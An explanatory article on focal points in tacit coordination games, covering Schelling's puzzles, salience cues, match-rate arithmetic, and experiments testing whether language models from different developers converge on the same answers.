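# Focal points across language-model families in coordination and division games without communication

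## What is a focal point, and how can two players see different ones?

A focal point is an answer that players choose because it stands out to them and they expect it to stand out to the others. The idea is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It matters when two parties must make matching choices but cannot talk, such as when a couple lose each other in a crowd, or when two drivers meet on a narrow lane and must both swerve left or both swerve right. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in 1960, and many people still call it a "Schelling point".

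Researchers have begun to set the same puzzles for language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies increasingly run these programs as agents that work alongside other agents. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that if different options stand out to different models, a pair of them may fail to coordinate even though each is competent by itself.

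In a tacit game, players choose without communicating or seeing each other's choices first. The simplest tacit games are pure coordination games, in which players earn something only if their answers match, and they do not care which answer they match on.

### Schelling's puzzles

You and a stranger have to meet in New York City. Nobody has told either of you where or when, you have no prior agreement, and you cannot contact each other. Where do you go, and at what time?

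In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) put this question to an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them picked noon. In other puzzles, two-fifths of respondents wrote 1 when asked to write the same positive number as everyone else, and 36 people said heads and 6 said tails when asked to match on one or the other. On a grid of sixteen squares, 24 out of 41 people ticked the upper left corner, where random choice would have put two or three. Focal points appeared even when the players' interests conflicted. In one puzzle, which game theorists call the Nash demand game, two people each claim part of $100 and get nothing if their claims add up to more than that, and 36 out of 40 respondents claimed $50.

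Schelling called the sample unscientific, but later work under better conditions supports the same conclusion. *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) describes an experiment in which Judith Mehta and colleagues asked two groups open questions such as "choose a year". The group that had a reason to match answers did so significantly more often than the group that had none.

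Trying to predict the other person is not enough. If you each go where you expect the other to go, each expectation depends on another, without end. Something in the situation has to end this regress, and in Schelling's words, it "depends on time and place and who the people are". Grand Central is a good example. As Schelling told Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, many of the original respondents were Yale students at a time when most men and women in New England attended separate colleges. Couples met in New York, and since their trains all ran to Grand Central, they found each other at the information desk there. By 2005, students almost never chose Grand Central.

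The puzzle came out of a road trip on which Schelling and two college friends lost one another in San Antonio. They then spent an afternoon working out, separately and in silence, where they would meet if it happened again in another city. All three chose the main post office. Every city has exactly one, any police officer can give directions to it, and public transport goes there. They also had a private reason, since they already went to main post offices to collect their mothers' letters, sent care of general delivery. A fourth traveller without that habit might well have chosen the town hall.

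### Why Nash equilibrium does not settle the matter

Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 match.

The standard tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. In symbols, with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if

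u₁(x\*, y\*) ≥ u₁(x, y\*) for every x open to player 1, and
u₂(x\*, y\*) ≥ u₂(x\*, y) for every y open to player 2.

If both players name 37, neither has a reason to switch, because naming any other number would lose. The same holds for every other matching pair, so the game has a hundred equilibria of this kind, all with the same payoff.

The payoffs don't distinguish the hundred numbers. The payoff table has the same prize in every diagonal cell, where the players' choices match, and nothing anywhere else. Swapping the labels 37 and 50 throughout leaves the table unchanged, as does swapping any other two. A rule based only on payoffs must therefore treat all hundred numbers alike, which means drawing one at random. Two players who both do this are also in equilibrium, because every number is equally likely to match a random partner's choice, but they win only one time in a hundred. People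 do better because they use information the table leaves out, such as the fact that 1 comes first, 50 is round, and 100 is the end of the list.

### The cues people use

An option's salience comes from what a player notices about it apart from its payoff. *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions* (Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster, 2000) tested two methods for helping software agents find focal points without communicating, using simulations over randomly generated problems. The paper considered four properties that can make an option stand out.

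| Cue | Which option has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The only one with some property | One red tile among grey ones |
| Uniqueness complement | The only one without some property | Mannheim in a list with Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, which are all capitals |
| Centrality | The point around which the options are symmetric | The middle square of a three-by-three grid |
| Extremeness | The largest or smallest in some respect | 1 or 100 in the number game |

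The first two cues are logically the same, since the only city that is not a capital is also the only provincial city. They differ in which property has to come to mind first.

The cues narrow a choice down, but often not to one answer. Aharon and colleagues note that people who play the number game tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. The numbers 1 and 100 are the extremes of the range, and 50 is near the middle. The exact middle is 50.5, so 51 is just as central as 50, but people favor 50 because it is round.

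Zuckerman and colleagues show how much a player's choice depends on how the player adds up the cues. They merge the two kinds of uniqueness into one, add a cue for being first in the list, and score the set {15, 18, 100, 8, 13}. The number 100 gets three points because it is in the middle of the list, is the largest, and is the only one with three digits. Three numbers get two points each: 8 is the smallest and the only single digit, 15 is first and one of only two odd numbers, and 13 is odd and the only prime. The number 18 gets no points, and 100 wins by one. A player who ignored the middle position would score 100, 15, 8 and 13 equally, and if that player also counted first place double, 15 would win. The two players would then choose different numbers, even though neither reasoned badly.

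Order matters in practice too, and the apparent preference for heads is partly a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. The same researchers asked some students "Heads or tails?" and others "Tails or heads?". When heads came first, 23 of 30 students chose heads, but when tails came first, 16 of 29 chose tails.

A salient cue can also draw players away from one that would work better. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid business students in San Diego $5 for matching a partner on one of three names. Every student first shuffled the names on cards, so list order could not help them match. When the names were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin (two little-known American presidents and a Chinese city), 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22% chose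 Tianjin, and the rest split almost evenly between the two famous men. The students could still see that Tianjin was different, since 80% of a separate group asked to agree on the item that differed from the others picked it from the same list. But most players in the matching game followed fame, which did not single out one name because both presidents were famous.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich connect this with two theories of how people find focal points. In cognitive hierarchy theories, some players simply pick what appeals to them, and others guess those picks and respond. Under team reasoning, players look for a rule that would serve everyone if everyone followed it, such as "take the odd one out". The two can lead to different answers from the same list. In earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, which Gneezy and Rottenstreich review, 44% of Dutch players who were trying to match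 chose Mannheim from the list in the table above, though only 17% had named it when guessing what a partner would freely pick. English players had a list of Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and 61% of them chose Paris. These results don't show a missed match, because the lists differed and no Dutch player was paired with an English one. But two players using the English list would fail to match if one looked for the odd one out and chose Calais while the other looked for the most famous city and chose Paris.

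### Two players, two salience functions

Aharon and colleagues put the idea into symbols. Let E be the set of Nash equilibria of a game; in the number game, take the hundred possible matches. A salience function S gives each equilibrium e a score S(e) ≥ 0 for how strongly it stands out to a player. A focal point is an equilibrium with the highest score:

e\* ∈ argmax S(e), taken over all e in E.

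One can also scale the scores to add up to 1 and read them as probabilities, which suits a player who does not always give the same answer.

Because E is finite, at least one equilibrium has the highest score, but several may share it. If two players use the same S and it has a tie at the top, each may break the tie differently. Aharon and colleagues remove ties by adding a small random amount η(e) to each score. Two equilibria eᵢ and eⱼ then tie only if η(eⱼ) − η(eᵢ) exactly equals S(eᵢ) − S(eⱼ), which has probability zero when the noise is continuous. For this to coordinate the players, both must receive the same random draw, which is close to letting them watch the same coin toss. With separate draws, they would still break the tie independently. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that the noise itself introduces some coordination.

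Now give the players different functions, S₁ and S₂. A game with two equilibria is enough to show the problem. Say the players can match on 5 or on 7, and

S₁(5) ≫ S₁(7), while S₂(7) ≫ S₂(5).

Each player has a clear focal point, but player 1 names 5 and player 2 names 7, so they win nothing. A shared random nudge will not help unless it is large enough to outweigh what one of them finds obvious. The paper's appendix concludes that with different functions "a unique focal point does not exist", which is a little too strong. The example proves only that a unique focal point is not guaranteed, and the appendix goes on to describe two situations in which players with different functions do coordinate.

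One of these uses symmetry to sort the equilibria into groups, called orbits, so that each player finds all the members of a group equally salient. If exactly one group has a single member, that member can serve as the focal point. On the three-by-three grid, rotations and reflections can move any corner to any other corner and any edge square to any other edge square, but the middle square stays where it is. Corners may stand out more than edges to player 1 and less to player 2, but a player who settles on either type still has four squares to choose from, while the middle square is the only one of its kind.

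This works only if players will give up a striking option because other options are just like it, and the salience function itself doesn't imply that they will. Schelling had some evidence that people do. In one of his experiments, players had to find each other on a map with a single house and many crossroads. All eleven who chose the house met, and the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones. When a map had many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

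No square in a four-by-four grid is unique, because its symmetries make the four corners equivalent, as well as the eight edge squares and the four inner squares. Schelling's respondents needed a cue from outside the geometry, and the upper left corner is where a page of English begins. Zuckerman and colleagues gave the same puzzle to 81 students who write from right to left. The upper left corner got 40 votes, and the upper right, where Schelling had reported no cluster, got 32. The researchers suggest writing direction as the cause, which seems likely, though they had no left-to-right group of their own for comparison.

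Players with different functions can also meet when several options are unique, as long as both rank the same one highest. On a map with one house, one crossroads and one pond, the players may disagree about how much the house stands out and whether the pond ranks above the crossroads, but they meet at the house if both rank it first.

### Match rates, dispersion and divergence

Researchers have to infer what stands out to a language model from its behaviour. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a training lineage, such as Llama, Qwen, Claude, GPT or Gemini. Aharon and colleagues, for instance, treat the large versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 as one family in part of their analysis. In self-play, a model faces another instance of itself. In cross-play, it faces a different model or a strategy that somebody else produced independently.

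Most language models produce answers partly by chance, so that the same question can bring different replies. Write p_A(x) for the probability that model A answers x. If A and B answer independently, their match rate is

M(A, B) = Σ p_A(x) p_B(x), summed over all answers x.

In an invented example, model A answers 7 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and model B does the reverse. In self-play, A matches itself with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and so does B. In cross-play, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Someone who tested each model only against itself would think both were good at the game.

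A missed match can have two sources. One is dispersion: a model is inconsistent and scatters its answers, so it misses even its own copies. The other is divergence, where two models are each fairly consistent but settle on different answers. Some algebra separates them exactly:

1 − M(A, B) = [1 − ½(M(A, A) + M(B, B))] + ½ Σ (p_A(x) − p_B(x))².

The left side is the chance of a miss in cross-play. The bracket is the average chance of a miss in self-play, which measures dispersion. The last term measures divergence and is zero only when the two models have identical distributions. In the example, the chance of a miss in cross-play is 0.82, of which 0.18 comes from dispersion and 0.64 from divergence.

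The difference matters for fixing the problem, because lowering the randomness in both models would remove the dispersion but here would make them match each other less often. If A always answered 7 and B always answered 5, each would always match a copy of itself but never the other. A model that chose 5 or 7 with equal probability would match each of A, B and a copy of itself half the time.

These probabilities apply only to a particular question, with a particular wording and order of options. A model that always picks the first option listed is consistent, but its answers will look scattered if the experimenter shuffles the list between runs. Two such models will always match if they are given the same order, but will match only by chance if each list is shuffled separately.

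Studies of human players usually have one answer from each of many people, and so they measure the agreement of a whole group. The coordination index is the chance that two different players, drawn at random from the group, gave the same answer. With n players, of whom m_j chose option j,

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The normalised coordination index is the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. In Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment with the two obscure presidents, the percentages correspond to 48 votes for Tianjin, 16 for Buchanan and 11 for Pierce. The coordination index is therefore 0.47, and the normalised index for the three options is 1.41. With Lincoln and Washington in the list, the normalised index was 1.03, barely better than chance.

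The normalised figure can mislead when games have different numbers of options, because its maximum is the number of options. Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails give about 1.50, only slightly above the Tianjin result, but 75% of pairs would match, compared with 47% in Tianjin.

Pooling answers from more than one model creates a bigger difficulty. If the pool has equal numbers of answers from the invented models A and B, half the answers are 7 and half are 5, so the coordination index is about 0.5. If 5 and 7 were the only options, the normalised index would be about 1, the same as if both models chose at random, even though each model gives its favourite answer nine times out of ten. Distinguishing these two cases requires separate match rates for A with A, B with B and A with B.

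## Do models from different developers match when they are told to?

In a small experiment with models from five developers, any two models gave the same answer a little less than half the time when told to match. Håvard Tveit Ihle, an AI researcher, described the experiment in *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The models were GPT-5 (OpenAI, at high reasoning effort), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), Grok 4 (xAI) and DeepSeek R1 (0528 version). All five came out in 2025 and are reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before they answer.

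Each model got the same 75 short prompts, ranging from "A number between 1 and 10" to "A surprising word". The instructions said that other AI models were answering the same prompt, and that a model would earn one point for each other model that gave exactly the same answer. No model saw another's answers, and there were no earlier rounds to learn from. Every match was between models from two different families.

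### Matches and misses

Each model had four partners, so it could make at most 4 matches per prompt. GPT-5 averaged 1.84, Claude and Grok 1.71, DeepSeek 1.69 and Gemini 1.64. Across all prompts, the five models' totals add up to 644 matches, or 322 matching pairs, since each pair is counted once for each model. Five models make ten pairs, so there were 750 chances to match over 75 prompts, and the models matched in 43% of them. If they had split three to two on every prompt, the rate would have been 40%.

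The ranking of the models means little, because only 15 points separate first place from last and each model answered each prompt once. With one answer per prompt, a model can't be compared with itself, so the scores can't show whether mismatches arise because each model's own answers vary or because the models' usual answers differ. When Grok answered "llama" to "An animal", while the others answered "dog" and "cat", it may have been giving its usual answer or a rare one.

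Some of the agreement is impressive. All five models answered 7 to "A number between 1 and 10". Five players choosing at random would all pick the same number only once in 10,000 tries, on average. All five models also answered "pond" to "A minor lake". Four of the five answered "An unusual phrase" with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

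Four also chose Springfield as "A minor town in the USA", and readers of the post tried to work out why. More than thirty states have a Springfield, but Fairview and Midway are more common names. Springfield is also the capital of Illinois, a sizeable city in Missouri and the home of the Simpsons. It stood out because it is probably the most famous of the common town names, even though it is a poor example of a minor town.

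Ihle had expected all the models to agree on "A moon", "An island", "An AI model" and "A string of length 2", but they did not fully agree on any of them. Grok answered "Grok" to "An AI model". Claude answered "None" to "The worst country", while the other four answered North Korea.

Models can fail to match even when they have found the same focal point. For "The funniest joke", DeepSeek and Grok both tried to write out the same joke about two hunters, which runs to more than 400 characters, but their texts differed slightly and so counted as a miss. The scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, although the instructions said that these mattered. One reader noticed that Gemini strongly tended to capitalise its first letter, so the match rate would probably have been lower under the rules the models were given.

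The prompt "A rich man" produced five different replies: "and a poor man", "A poor man", "If I were a Rich Man", "nothing" and a reference to the camel and the eye of a needle. A reader concluded that the models had not understood the task and suggested adding a worked example. Ihle answered that the models' written reasoning showed they understood it, and that models gave strange answers when they could find no obvious focal point and named something anyway. The replies are consistent with both explanations. Some continue the phrase and others name something associated with it, so the models seem to have differed on what kind of answer the prompt called for.

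### Shared bias, or reasoning about the partner?

Another reader argued that the matches looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". On this view, models trained on much the same text tend to give the same answers whether or not they have a partner. The reader added that the experiment's design could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Ihle disagreed and quoted Claude's reasoning about "An island". In it, Claude called the task a coordination game, considered what other AI models would converge on, and looked for a "schelling point answer", a term the instructions did not use.

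The quotation shows that Claude recognised the game, but not that this changed its answer. A model's first thought is also a reasonable guess at what a similar model will say, so careful reasoning about the partner can produce the same answer as no reasoning at all. The two should produce different answers only when the default answer is a poor choice for matching, as it was when Grok answered "Grok". A model that thought carefully about its partners should have expected few of them to name a competitor's product.

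The answer "pond" to "A minor lake", however, might be evidence that the instruction to match produced the agreement. Ihle remarked that it is not a natural reply, and a model with no partner might name an actual small lake instead. But if models say "pond" without the instruction too, the agreement is only a shared habit. Ihle agreed that the experiment lacked this comparison, and proposed asking for very short answers to the same prompts with no mention of scoring or matching. No people played the game, so Ihle's view that the models were probably better at it than a person answering quickly was only an impression.

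### Pick, guess and coordinate

Aharon and colleagues did compare answers with and without an instruction to match, using other models and multiple-choice questions. They took the questions from *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), which tested whether cognitive hierarchy theory or team reasoning better explains how people in Amsterdam and Nottingham find focal points. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

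Each city had 14 questions, each with a short list of options that were all worth the same number of points. The questions came with three instructions. Under "pick", players chose an option and earned its points. Under "guess", they tried to name the option a partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both players earned the points only if they chose the same option.

The main analysis covers seven open-weight models from three developers: the 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, the 72B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2 and 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each model was asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. Under "guess" and "coordinate", the prompt described the partner only as "another LLM", so a model could not know whether its partner was a copy of itself. The models were not actually paired during the runs. The researchers pooled the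 answers afterwards and calculated how often two of them would match, which is legitimate because players in a tacit game do not communicate.

The table gives the average normalised coordination index when models got only the basic instruction, with no hints. Random choice scores about 1. The Llama and Qwen columns each pool the answers of the large models in that family.

| City | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
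|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The "pick" rows provide the kind of baseline that the LessWrong experiment lacked. People who were free to pick agreed barely more than chance, and the instruction to coordinate raised their score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. Llama's score rose by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 in both cities. Llama did worse when guessing a partner's choice than when choosing freely. Most of the agreement within these two families was present without any mention of a partner, which favours the shared-bias explanation for them. Whether that explanation also applies to GPT-5 and the other four, which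 are newer and trained to reason at length, remains open.

### Days, states, years and prizes

Results differed greatly between questions, which the averages do not show. One question in Nottingham offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. When people had to guess or coordinate, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. The models chose Saturday night almost every time once a prompt told them to think about culture, so they did know what it means to people.

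Another list was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who were trying to match chose Florida, and their index of 2.88 means that about 58% of pairs would have matched. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to Florida's beaches, theme parks and general fame. Ontario is the only one not an American state, so a player looking for the odd one out would choose it. The models almost always chose whichever place came first in the list, instead of settling on Florida or Ontario.

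When people guessed which of the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 a partner would choose, they mostly picked 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number of the five. Each choice is the only option with some property, but most people immediately notice that 2000 is a round number that begins a new millennium, and hardly anyone knows that 1979 is prime. Two players can both look for the odd one out and still fail to match because they notice different properties.

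The question about prizes is the most relevant to the dispute over reasoning. The options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People chose money, and their index rose from 1.46 when they picked freely to 4.33 when they tried to coordinate, close to the maximum of 5. The models scored 2.80 when picking, 1.89 when guessing and 2.71 when coordinating. Under "pick" they usually chose chocolate or money, and under "coordinate" their most common answer was chocolate. The instruction to match affected what the models chose but did not make them agree more often.

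### The first option and the middle option

The models often explained that they chose the first option because another language model would probably do the same. Aharon and colleagues call this rule largely uninformative, which is fair in their experiment because the order of the options changed between runs. The prompt did not tell the models whether their partner saw the options in the same order, so the rule relied on an assumption they could not check.

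This habit also affects how to read the scores in the table. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options. Two of its answers match for certain if they share an ordering, and otherwise one time in five. With three orderings, about a third of all pairs share an ordering, so the expected match rate is

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5) ≈ 0.47.

Multiplying that by the five options gives a normalised index of about 2.3. A model that ignored what the options were could therefore beat the 2.18 that people in Nottingham scored when they tried to coordinate. The same is true of several models pooled together if they all saw the same three orderings. If each model had its own orderings, the pooled figure would be lower. Three orderings are too few to remove the effect, so the scores for Llama and Qwen probably overstate how far the models agree about the options themselves.

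Aharon and colleagues also found a preference for central options. They used GPT-5.2 to sort the answers by four cues (uniqueness, uniqueness complement, centrality and extremeness), then compared people's choices with those of GPT-oss-120B. In Nottingham, people used every cue except the uniqueness complement, while GPT-oss relied heavily on centrality. In Amsterdam, GPT-oss spread its choices more evenly, and people moved towards the uniqueness complement when they had to coordinate, which is also where they improved. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on list order because it rests on one model's choices and another model's judgment of what counts as central. It is not obvious, for example, which of five times of the week is central.

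### More reasoning did not help

More reasoning did not reliably raise GPT-oss's scores in either city, and sometimes it lowered them. Aharon and colleagues tested this by giving the same models the same questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the logs, GPT-oss-120B's arguments became increasingly elaborate but often ended with the model picking the first option in the list, a poor plan when the list is shuffled.

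Extra thought could also lead the model to overly clever answers. When a prompt placed GPT-oss-120B at high effort in Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club, Nottingham Forest, won the league. From a list of colours it chose red, the club's colour. These associations are sensible, but the people in Nottingham mostly guessed 2000 for the year.

A likely reason is that longer reasoning turns up more cues without showing which one the partner will use. For example, a model can find good reasons to pick a prime-numbered year, the year a new millennium began or the year of a football title. People avoid this problem by settling on whatever is obvious. However, the test covered only one model family, and a model with different training might make better use of the extra time.

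### One family compared with several

Aharon and colleagues also scored the answers of all seven models pooled together and the answers of each family pooled separately. The family pools scored higher on every task.

The difference is easiest to see in Nottingham. When all seven models were pooled, people clearly beat them at guessing and coordinating. Taken separately, Llama beat people at both tasks, while Qwen beat them at guessing and narrowly lost at coordinating, 2.14 to 2.18. The remark in the paper's appendix that people still outperform single families on these two tasks does not fit the averages for Llama and Qwen. It may be true of GPT-oss, which the table of averages leaves out.

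A little arithmetic shows what a lower pooled score implies. The pool has three Llama models, two Qwen models and two GPT-oss models. If each contributes the same number of answers, the share of random pairs that come from a single family is

(3² + 2² + 2²) / 7² = 17/49 ≈ 35%.

The other 65% are cross-family pairs. The pooled index is the average of the single-family and cross-family indices, weighted by these shares, so if it is lower than the single-family index, the cross-family index must be lower still. For example, using invented numbers, if pairs within a family scored 2.3 and the whole pool scored 2.0, cross-family pairs would have to score about 1.8.

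This is the study's best evidence that the families have different focal points, but it is indirect. The pooled scores appear only as bars in a chart, and the paper gives no match rates for particular pairs, such as Llama with Qwen. If GPT-oss were much less consistent than the other two families, that alone would lower the pooled score, even if all three had the same focal points. The family pools also mix several versions of a model, so they do not measure self-play.

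In a similar test, Aharon and colleagues drew 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two combined. Under "coordinate", people had matched each other well but did worse when half of their possible partners were language models. The combined group's index was 0.54 lower than the human one in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. Under "pick", the change was small in both cities (a gain of 0.09 and a loss of 0.19), as one would expect given that people agreed little to begin with.

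### What models share when nobody asks them to match

The "pick" results suggest that much of the agreement between models comes from shared defaults. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such defaults in ordinary requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. The models had no partner and no reward for matching.

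Long answers rarely match word for word, so the researchers compared their meaning. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how close two lists were on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers and used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. The paper also gives an example of two identical answers, but this is weaker evidence of matching across families because both came from Qwen models.

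Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity score of 0.8 with the scores of pairs of answers chosen at random from their whole collection, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs usually answer different requests, and that any two sensible replies to the same request will be more alike than that. They instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they judged whether two ideas differed, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

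The objection is good, and Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that their random pairs are not a matched baseline. Some similarity still needs explaining after the re-analysis. In the original data, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but that figure comes from a test of how often a model repeats itself, so it is weak evidence about agreement between families. For agreement between different models, it is better to compare the averages of 0.71 to 0.82 with the new baseline of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar models are hardly closer than two answers with different ideas, while the most similar are well above that level. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different selections of models and requests.

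Another measure from Jiang and colleagues does compare different models. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of all 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model's answers resembled only each other, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. A count of eight means that the models' answers overlap, but each model still has recognisable patterns of its own.

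Counting ideas directly reveals more about focal points than measuring similarity does. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the answers Jiang and colleagues collected from 43 open-weight models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

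No one has collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be copying a human habit. Whether they are matters for the original paper's concern that AI will narrow human creativity. It matters much less for coordination, because a shared cliché helps two models match wherever it came from.

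Time is an unusually good subject for matching, though, because it was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Among the new answers that offered only one metaphor, 85% used a river, so two drawn at random would both use one about 72% of the time. Across all twelve subjects, which included love, travel and the Internet, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, so two such answers would share that idea only about a quarter of the time.

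## What happens when two opposite conventions are equally good?

Some coordination problems have two opposite solutions that work equally well. Traffic flows as well on the left as on the right, as long as everyone keeps to the same side. A convention is arbitrary if it could be swapped for an equally good opposite. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, describes a convention as a "self-sustaining regularity" that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. People follow a convention because others do, but this doesn't help two players who have never met.

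Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models in this situation in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Zero-shot coordination means that separately developed agents must work together the first time they meet, without talking or practising beforehand. The researchers used nine small games, focusing on one called Cat and Dog. In the prompts, they told the models that they would be scored with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them.

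### The Cat and Dog game

Alice and Bob stand on opposite sides of a wall. Alice has a cat or a dog on her side, with equal probability, and Bob has to say which it is. The two share every gain and loss. Alice moves first. Bob can see a lamp, but he can see the animal only if Alice removes the wall.

| Player | Move | Points for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Turn on a lamp on Bob's side | 0 |
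| Alice | Leave the lamp off | 0 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Quit, which ends the game | 1 |
| Bob | Name the right animal | 10 |
| Bob | Name the wrong animal | −10 |
| Bob | Quit | 0.5 |

Two players who had agreed on a code could score 10 every time, whether the code was "light on means cat" or "light on means dog".

Without an agreement, it depends on how likely Bob is to read the lamp as Alice means it. If that probability is q and Bob guesses, the lamp earns on average

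10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

Removing the wall costs 5 and lets Bob earn 10, for a certain gain of 5. The lamp is better only if q is above 75%. A stranger is as likely to use one code as the other, so q is 50% and the lamp is worth nothing on average, which is less than quitting is worth. Alice should therefore remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal.

Bob needs much less confidence. Once Alice has used the lamp, quitting earns him only 0.5, so guessing is better whenever q is above 52.5%. If he has no idea what she means, he should quit, but even a slight leaning toward one meaning justifies a guess.

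The game comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), which used it to test a way of training agents for unknown partners. The agents interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random, but expect sensible play from then on. Bob therefore learns nothing about the animal from the lamp, but he can see the cat once the wall is gone, even if Alice removed it at random. The expectation of sensible play is also needed, because Alice would never pay 5 to show Bob something if she expected him to keep playing at random and probably ignore it. Meta AI (2022) gives a similar example in which Alice can send Bob a number for free or pay $1 to show him a card, and expects human strangers to show the card.

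### Two "natural" codes

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that "there is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and noted that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It tried for 10 instead, turning on the light to mean cat because an action usually stands for the first option and doing nothing for the second. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the natural convention was "light on = dog", because a light is an active warning, so it guessed dog and the pair lost 10 points.

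Hayler and colleagues point out that GPT-5.2 never considered quitting, but this lost it little, since quitting is only half a point better than a blind guess. Gemini made the more serious mistake. Its choice required being 75% sure of its partner's reading, yet it had just noted that neither reading was better.

Gemini 3 Pro used this code consistently, so it did well with copies of itself and badly with other models. In the main experiment, with ten games per pairing, scores between different models were well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. In a smaller experiment with newer versions of Grok and Gemini, the score for each pairing is an average over five games.

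| Alice | Bob: Grok 4.5 | Bob: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob: DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

With only five games per pairing and standard errors of up to about 4 points, no single average means much. But only one mix of 10s, 5s and −10s fits each pairing's average and standard error, so the results of the individual games can be worked out. Models from different families played 60 games. Alice removed the wall in 45 of them and used the lamp in 15, after which Bob guessed right 5 times and wrong 10 times. Bob did no better than a coin toss would have, and the lamp games pulled the cross-family average down to 2.9.

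Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the lamp, but Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice. A partner that had learned Gemini 3 Pro's convention would therefore have been wrong about what Gemini 3.1 Pro would do.

### One hundred answers to the same question

Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times to see how it usually played. In Alice's role, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B (from the French company Mistral) and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the lamp on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could learn nothing from it. The GPT models sometimes did the same and otherwise removed the wall. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75% of the time.

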